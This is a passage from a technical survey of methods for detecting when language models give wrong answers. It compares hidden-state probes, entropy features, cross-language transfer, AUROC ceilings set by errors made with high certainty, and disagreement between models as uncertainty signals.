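A probe trained on one kind of question may learn something that doesn't apply to others. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) tested this in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, using 16 question sets on facts, common sense, science, maths and programming. They trained a linear probe for each set and layer to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the more likely the answer is to be wrong.

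At the best layer, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B classified between 58% and 76% of answers correctly on their own question sets, where guessing would give 50%. On other sets, most of them did little better than guessing. The main exceptions were sets that test similar skills. Probes from one maths set often worked on the other maths sets, and the fact-lookup sets showed a similar pattern. The probe directions from different sets were close to perpendicular. Cohen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models carry several distinct types of uncertainty.

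The evidence for separate types is weaker than it looks. Two probes may point in different directions and still agree on most answers if their inputs overlap heavily. The low accuracy on other question sets is stronger evidence, but accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off. If hidden states shift as a whole between two question sets, a probe may place nearly every answer on one side of its cut-off while still ranking the answers well. AUROC would distinguish such a probe from one that ranks answers poorly, because it measures ranking without using a cut-off.

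Other results suggest that a probe's training data matters more than its form. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on long answers about many subjects, and the probes did as well on unfamiliar medical questions as on LongFact. For the 8B model, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of probes trained on trivia when tested on trivia. Probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, no matter how many trivia examples they were trained on. Han and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry with Llama 3.1 8B. Moving from LongFact to biographies lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75, while moving from biographies to LongFact lowered it from 0.86 to 0.71.

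Instruction tuning, which trains a raw language model to follow requests, may also help. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, it raised the probes' average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B from 69% to 73%. Obeso's team used only instruction-tuned models, while Cohen's team used mostly raw ones.

Yang and colleagues compared how well the handcrafted features in TriLens and the learned features in SAPLMA transfer between datasets. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, average AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.848 for TriLens and from 0.778 to 0.678 for SAPLMA. The smaller drop for TriLens is consistent with the idea that entropy means much the same thing whatever the question is about. But the same doubt about the answers applies here. If the wrong answers in all four datasets are texts to which the model assigns low probability, a detector of improbable text would transfer well between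 them without necessarily identifying the model's own errors.

### Transfer between languages

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested handcrafted features on answers that six models, all able to write English and Arabic, wrote themselves. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and a human annotator who couldn't see its labels agreed with 91% of them. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, supplied 772 questions in English and in Arabic translation. The other question set, HalluScore, was written in Arabic and covers other subjects, such as Arab culture and religion.

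The features form three groups. The hidden-state group measures how much the hidden states change between every second layer, using cosine similarity and a distance between distributions, and the attention group does the same for attention weights. The token-probability group contains summaries such as the lowest top probability in the answer. For a model with 32 layers, there are 30, 30 and 16 features respectively. A small network combines them. These are the AUROCs averaged over all models and both directions of transfer:

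| Test questions compared with training questions | Hidden states | Attention | Token probabilities | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same set | 0.684 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.715 |
| Same questions, other language | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.578 | 0.605 |
| Other Arabic set | 0.647 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.687 |
| Other set and other language | 0.560 | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.619 |

Changing the language hurt performance much more than changing the subject within Arabic. Across languages, the hidden-state features were the weakest group and barely better than guessing, although Alansari and colleagues call them the most transferable. For Silma, a model built for Arabic, the full combination scored only 0.43 from English to Arabic and 0.44 from Arabic to English, so wrong answers tended to look safer than correct ones. Simplicity alone doesn't make handcrafted features transfer well. Arabic splits into tokens differently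 from English and gives lower token probabilities, so the same feature value can mean different things in the two languages.

Alansari and colleagues had already adjusted for this shift before applying a classifier to the other language, by rescaling each feature so that its values had the same distribution in both languages. This rescaling requires no labels, but it requires a batch of answers in the new language, so a system couldn't use it to score its first Arabic answer.

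The HalluScore results are based on very few correct answers. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, was 0.978 for Phi-4-mini in every run. A detector that flags every answer gets exactly this score if 197 of the 206 test answers are wrong and 9 are correct. By the same arithmetic, Aya answered 12 questions correctly. Training on Arabic TruthfulQA instead of HalluScore raised AUROC on HalluScore from 0.57 to 0.72 for Phi-4-mini and from 0.80 to 0.86 for Aya, but with so few correct answers, these differences could be due to chance.

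Among the token-probability features, Alansari and colleagues found entropy more informative and more stable than counts of improbable tokens or jumps in probability. They based this on the distribution of values within each dataset, not on transfer tests. On the Arabic version of TruthfulQA, the entropies of correct and wrong answers overlapped heavily for most models. The proposed explanation is that Arabic words take many forms, so a model can spread probability across several forms of a word even when its answer is correct.

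Their entropy isn't ordinary token entropy, however. With pₜ for the highest probability at token t in an answer of T tokens, the formula is

−Σ pₜ ln pₜ / ln T

As printed, this feature grows with the length of the answer. Five tokens with a top probability of 0.9 each give 0.29, and twenty such tokens give 0.63. Some of its apparent value may therefore come from answer length.

### The case for each approach

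A summary such as entropy shows how uncertain the model was, but not what the subject was or whether the name was familiar. Hidden states contain more of this information, and a probe can use it. Obeso and colleagues cite research that found directions in hidden states marking whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. These directions affect whether the model answers or declines. The case for a linear probe is strong on long answers, where it beats every uncertainty signal by a wide margin and adds almost no computation.

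For short factual answers, handcrafted features remain competitive. Token entropy beat the linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA without labels. A logistic regression on the CVS Health study's 19 signals has only 20 parameters, and its performance often levels off by 200 labelled answers, while the linear probe for the same Llama model has 4,097 parameters. Han and colleagues trained on between 1,500 and 4,500 claims per model, and Obeso's team used 2,000 annotated long answers for each of its three secondary models.

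Labels aren't always expensive, though. Han and colleagues put the cost of checking claims automatically by web search at about $6.60 per 1,000, so the 3,374 claims for their 8B probe would cost about $22. Labels on one model's answers can also be used to train a probe for another model. When Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for a Mistral model on text from Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own text. The case for handcrafted features is stronger where only an expert can grade the answers or where errors are rare.

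Another advantage is that people can inspect the weights. If answer length has a large weight, the user can see that the confidence model may depend on the format of the questions, as happened on SQuAD in the BNY study. The user can't see this from a weight on neuron 103, so a probe requires separate checks, such as matching correct and wrong answers by length. This advantage depends on having few features and a simple combiner. TriLens uses handcrafted features, but it feeds 96 overlapping entropies into a network with 23,000 weights, so people could learn little by inspecting them.

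A single classifier can also combine the two approaches. Liu, Pan and colleagues tested an early version in 2024, adding hidden states to entropy features. HaluNet (2025), by Tong, Zhang and colleagues, combines token probabilities, entropy and hidden states in one network. If a probe already captures most of what entropy measures, adding entropy will help little. It could still help when labeled examples are scarce, because the classifier doesn't have to learn from them how to compute entropy.

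TriLens and probes require internal numbers that commercial services don't provide, so users of those services are often limited to signals from text and sometimes token probabilities. As a partial workaround for probes, Han and colleagues had open Llama models read claims written by GPT-4o-mini and applied their probes to the Llama models' hidden states. The AUROC was 0.625 with the 3B model and 0.708 with the 405B model. These probes can't measure GPT-4o-mini's own uncertainty, so whatever they detect must come from the wording of the claim or from what the Llama model knows.

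## Answers that are wrong every time, and evidence from other models

A language model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it as consistently as it repeats a fact. Gemma 3 27B did this with Walter Matthau's first film. A confidence model then gives the wrong answer high confidence, which is reasonable given its inputs, because most answers with such signals are correct.

### A ceiling on ranking

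Suppose that a share q of a model's errors has the same joint distribution of signals as its correct answers. Some of these hidden errors may look doubtful, but correct answers look doubtful in the same way and equally often. If one draws a hidden error and a correct answer at random, any score computed from the signals ranks the correct answer higher half the time, with ties counted as half. With A for the AUROC on the remaining errors:

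AUROC = q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × A ≤ 1 − q/2

The limit follows because A is at most 1. If q is 0.4, no combination of these signals can have an AUROC above 0.80, however many labelled answers it is trained on.

An observed AUROC of 0.78 is compatible with q = 0.4 if the score separates the other errors almost perfectly (A = 0.97). It is equally compatible with q = 0.2 and A = 0.85, or with no hidden errors and A = 0.78. The observed AUROC gives only an upper limit on q, here 2 × (1 − 0.78) = 0.44. The value of q also depends on which signals are used, so adding a new one could lower it.

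The trade-off between false alarms and errors caught is more informative than the AUROC. If no errors are hidden (q = 0) and scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.78 means catching 29% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate and 86% at a 50% rate. If 40% of errors are hidden (q = 0.4) and the scores for the rest are normally distributed, the same AUROC means catching 52% of errors at the 5% rate and 80% at the 50% rate. Hidden errors make the ROC curve rise steeply and then flatten, though it takes many labelled errors to see this reliably.

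Hidden errors also limit how much a system can improve its accuracy by refusing to answer. If 120 of the 300 errors in the earlier example of 1,000 answers are hidden, a filter that catches all of the other 180 still leaves 700 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, an accuracy of 85%. Withholding more answers removes correct answers and hidden errors in equal proportion, so accuracy stays at 85%, and a system that had to guarantee 95% would end up refusing every question.

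In the BNY study, the samples all agreed for 39% to 99% of errors. Token probabilities still detected some of those errors, so the 39% to 99% figure is not an estimate of q.

### Errors made with high certainty

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly. For each of seven versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, they selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that the model answered correctly in repeated attempts. They then placed each question in a longer prompt, such as a message from a child who needs help with a school project, and kept those the model now got wrong.

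They measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. About 20% of Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B's certainty on its errors was equal to or slightly higher than Gemma 2 9B's.

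These rates don't measure q either, because any imperfect score leaves some errors on the wrong side of its cut-off. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, rates of 10% to 40% correspond to AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.64, the usual range for a single signal.

Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors under two different prompts. When they measured certainty by first-token probability, the two sets of errors shared 18% to 36% of their combined questions, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. This overlap rules out pure noise but doesn't establish a separate kind of error, because a question that produces high certainty under one prompt will tend to do so under another.

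The model answers all these questions correctly when they are asked plainly, so varying the prompt, as Pedapati and colleagues did, should expose many of the errors. A false answer that the model gives under every rewording is harder to detect, and Simhi and colleagues left that case to later work.

### Errors from learned associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this harder case more directly. They argue that some errors come from the same recall process as correct answers. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago".

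Researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions each about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For every wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's as coming from a learned association, because the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

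They then tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The probes learned from 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | Llama, association errors | Llama, other errors | Mistral, association errors | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
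| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Token probability does not help detect association errors. Agreement and the last-state probe do better than chance, but no signal in the table separates these errors well from correct answers.

In a further experiment, Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions it had answered with errors other than association errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of the questions that led to association errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training therefore had about the same effect on association errors as on correct answers.

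The ceiling for these questions is higher than 0.80, however. If a score could not distinguish Llama's association errors from correct answers but separated all the other errors perfectly, its AUROC would be 0.92. Associations accounted for about 1% of Llama's errors on the least-known people and 29% on the best-known, where the ceiling would be 0.85. The exact shares depend on the cut-off, since many correct answers must also show a smaller-than-average change.

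If larger models mainly eliminate errors about obscure subjects, association errors will make up a larger share of the remaining errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports a related trend in errors that a model repeats in every sample, which stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. All four kinds of detection method it tested had clear difficulty with these errors.

### Uncertainty from gradients

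Another possible signal is how firmly training has fixed an answer in the model's weights. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, measure how much an answer's average token probability p̄ would change if the weights changed slightly. With g for the gradient of p̄ with respect to all the weights, and Σ for the covariance of the weights that the training data would allow:

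Var(p̄) ≈ gᵀ Σ g

Computing Σ requires the training data, so the method replaces it with the identity matrix. This leaves ‖g‖², the sum of the squared gradients. The method combines this with the average of p(1 − p) over the answer's tokens, which is highest when the probabilities are near 0.5. Computing both numbers takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which makes the method 46 to 107 times faster than the baselines it was timed against.

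They tested four open models on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. These are the average AUROCs:

| Signal | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Average p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gradient norm and p(1 − p) | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm performs near chance on TriviaQA because a model may be equally confident in its correct and wrong answers there. This would make sense for a falsehood that appears often in the training text, because the model could learn it as firmly as a fact.

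The results are only weak evidence of hidden errors, though. P(True) reached 0.69 on the same TriviaQA answers, so those errors were partly detectable. Semantic entropy scored 0.55, far below the 0.73 to 0.82 that three other studies found for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, which suggests that something in the sampling or grading lowered the scores. TruthfulQA is more informative, since no signal exceeded 0.63 on questions chosen to elicit learned falsehoods. P(True) in particular lost most of its predictive power, as one would expect if the model has learned the misconception as fact.

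### Why probes can still look successful

Some studies of hidden states seem to contradict these findings. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) sampled several answers to each question and labeled the question "known" if all were correct and "unknown" if all were wrong. Linear probes distinguished the two groups with high accuracy. Obeso and colleagues' probes also scored well above 0.9 on TriviaQA for a 70-billion-parameter model.

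The two sets of results can both be right if the probes mainly detect missing knowledge. Answers can be "all wrong" but different each time, so the "unknown" group can consist largely of scattered guesses. Overall AUROC can also be high even if a probe does much worse on a minority of the errors. With the figures for Llama in Cheang and colleagues' tests, a probe that scored 0.93 on other errors and 0.69 on association errors would score 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89 overall.

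A better test would use only questions where all the samples agree, and check whether a probe can separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. If the probe still works on subjects absent from its own training data, hidden states contain evidence that agreement between samples does not capture. This could happen if the model was trained on both the true claim and the false one, and its hidden states reflect the conflict. If it was trained only on the false claim, a probe would probably have nothing to detect.

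*Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection of repeated errors with a cross-model probe, which uses a second model. This fits the idea that some of the evidence needed to detect these errors lies outside the model that gave the answer.

### Disagreement between companies' models

Two models that learned from different data may both be certain of an answer and still contradict each other. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use such contradictions as a signal. With s for the similarity in meaning between two answers, they define

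AU = 1 − average s between the model's own answers

TU = 1 − average s between the model's answers and those of a group of models

EU = TU − AU

AU, TU and EU stand for aleatoric, total and epistemic uncertainty. AU measures how inconsistent the model's answers are with each other. EU measures how much more they agree with each other than with the group's answers.

Suppose a model always names "The Gangster" as Matthau's first film, so AU is 0. If one of four other models also names "The Gangster" and three name "The Kentuckian", and s is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, TU and EU are both 0.75. For the ten answers about Gomez, seven for Astin and three for Cassidy, AU is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. If all the other models answer Astin, TU is 0.30 and EU is −0.12. EU is negative because the model's answers match the other models' answers more often than they match each other.

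Hamidieh and colleagues describe TU as the sum of AU and EU, but AU cancels out, leaving only the model's average disagreement with the group. In their main tests the group apparently includes the model itself, so one fifth of TU still measures self-consistency. Like semantic entropy, TU doesn't depend on which answer the system shows.

The group consists of Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, each from a different company. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says more complex ways of choosing the group worked less well. For example, adding random noise to copies of one model helped less than using different models.

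They computed AU from ten answers by one model and TU from two answers by each of the five models, so that both used the same number of answers. They measured similarity as the cosine between sentence embeddings, and Llama 3 70B graded the answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models for eight of the ten tasks.

| Dataset | AU | EU | TU | Gain of TU over AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
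| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 | +0.151 |
| CoQA | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 | +0.141 |
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 | +0.051 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 | +0.043 |
| AmbigQA | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 | +0.037 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 | +0.034 |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 | +0.032 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 | +0.024 |

The evidence is strongest on HotpotQA, where TU beat AU for all five models. The gain on CoQA is much less certain because only 100 questions came from each dataset, and each model got just three to seven of the CoQA questions wrong.

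EU also helped where self-consistency had failed. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU across all tasks, wrong answers had significantly higher EU than correct ones, so other models provided evidence about whether the answers the model kept repeating were correct.

Drawing more samples from one model helps less than adding other models. In a separate test on TriviaQA, going from 5 samples to 20 raised the average AUROC of AU only from 0.74 to 0.77, while TU reached 0.89 with one answer from each of the five models. (With two answers from each, TU scored 0.87 in this test but 0.82 in the main results, so the two tests probably used different questions or grades.) Loading the extra models takes time. On a single graphics processor, ten answers took 244 seconds from one model and 392 seconds from five.

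TU also beat AU on SimpleQA for two commercial models. For GPT-4o, TU had an AUROC of 0.70 and AU had 0.59. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 0.58 and 0.53. But Chauhan and colleagues reached 0.838 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA with a single signal and 0.874 with an ensemble, without using another model's answers in either case. The set-ups differ, but TU has beaten mostly weak baselines so far, and Hamidieh and colleagues did not test how much TU would add to a trained ensemble.

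Even the best weights of AU and EU for each dataset, chosen with hindsight, improved on the equal sum by at most 0.025. The choice of similarity measure mattered more. On TriviaQA, measuring similarity with a model that checks whether one answer implies another raised TU's average AUROC from 0.817 to 0.857, probably because sentences that name different people can have similar embeddings.

### Where other models help least

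Disagreement between models is a good warning only if the other models usually agree with the answer when it is right. This condition fails on open-ended tasks, where two correct answers can differ in meaning, and on questions where the model under test is more accurate than the others. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, where TU lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626.

Shared errors are a more basic limit. If every model has learned the same falsehood, they all agree, and TU is as low as for a well-known fact. Let h be the share of hidden errors that the other models repeat. Even if the other models expose all the rest, the AUROC can't exceed

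1 − qh/2

With q = 0.4 and h = 0.5, the ceiling rises from 0.80 to 0.90. With h = 1, it doesn't move.

h should be highest on TruthfulQA, which had the smallest gain of the eight datasets. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to the variety of acceptable answers, but misconceptions common to all five models would have the same effect. They acknowledge that similar training data can make models agree on errors, and say they examine the problem in detail. But their analysis measures how much the models overlap in the questions they get right, not how often they give the same wrong answer, so it doesn't estimate h.

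### Smaller models as predictors

The other models needn't be as capable as the one being tested. For Mistral 7B, TU improved on AU even when the only other model was less than half its size. In 2023, Shrivastava and colleagues had already used Llama 2's probabilities to rank GPT-4's answers. A year later, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* reported that smaller, weaker models can predict with high accuracy whether a frontier model will answer a question correctly.

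This is plausible because questions about obscure subjects tend to be hard for models of any size, so a small model's uncertainty can indicate a hard question even when the larger model shows none. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) found that smaller models judged their own answers about as reliably as larger ones, although they answered less accurately. The paper didn't test whether a small model can judge a larger one's answers. If both models had learned a popular misconception from the same websites, the small model would probably predict that the larger one was right.
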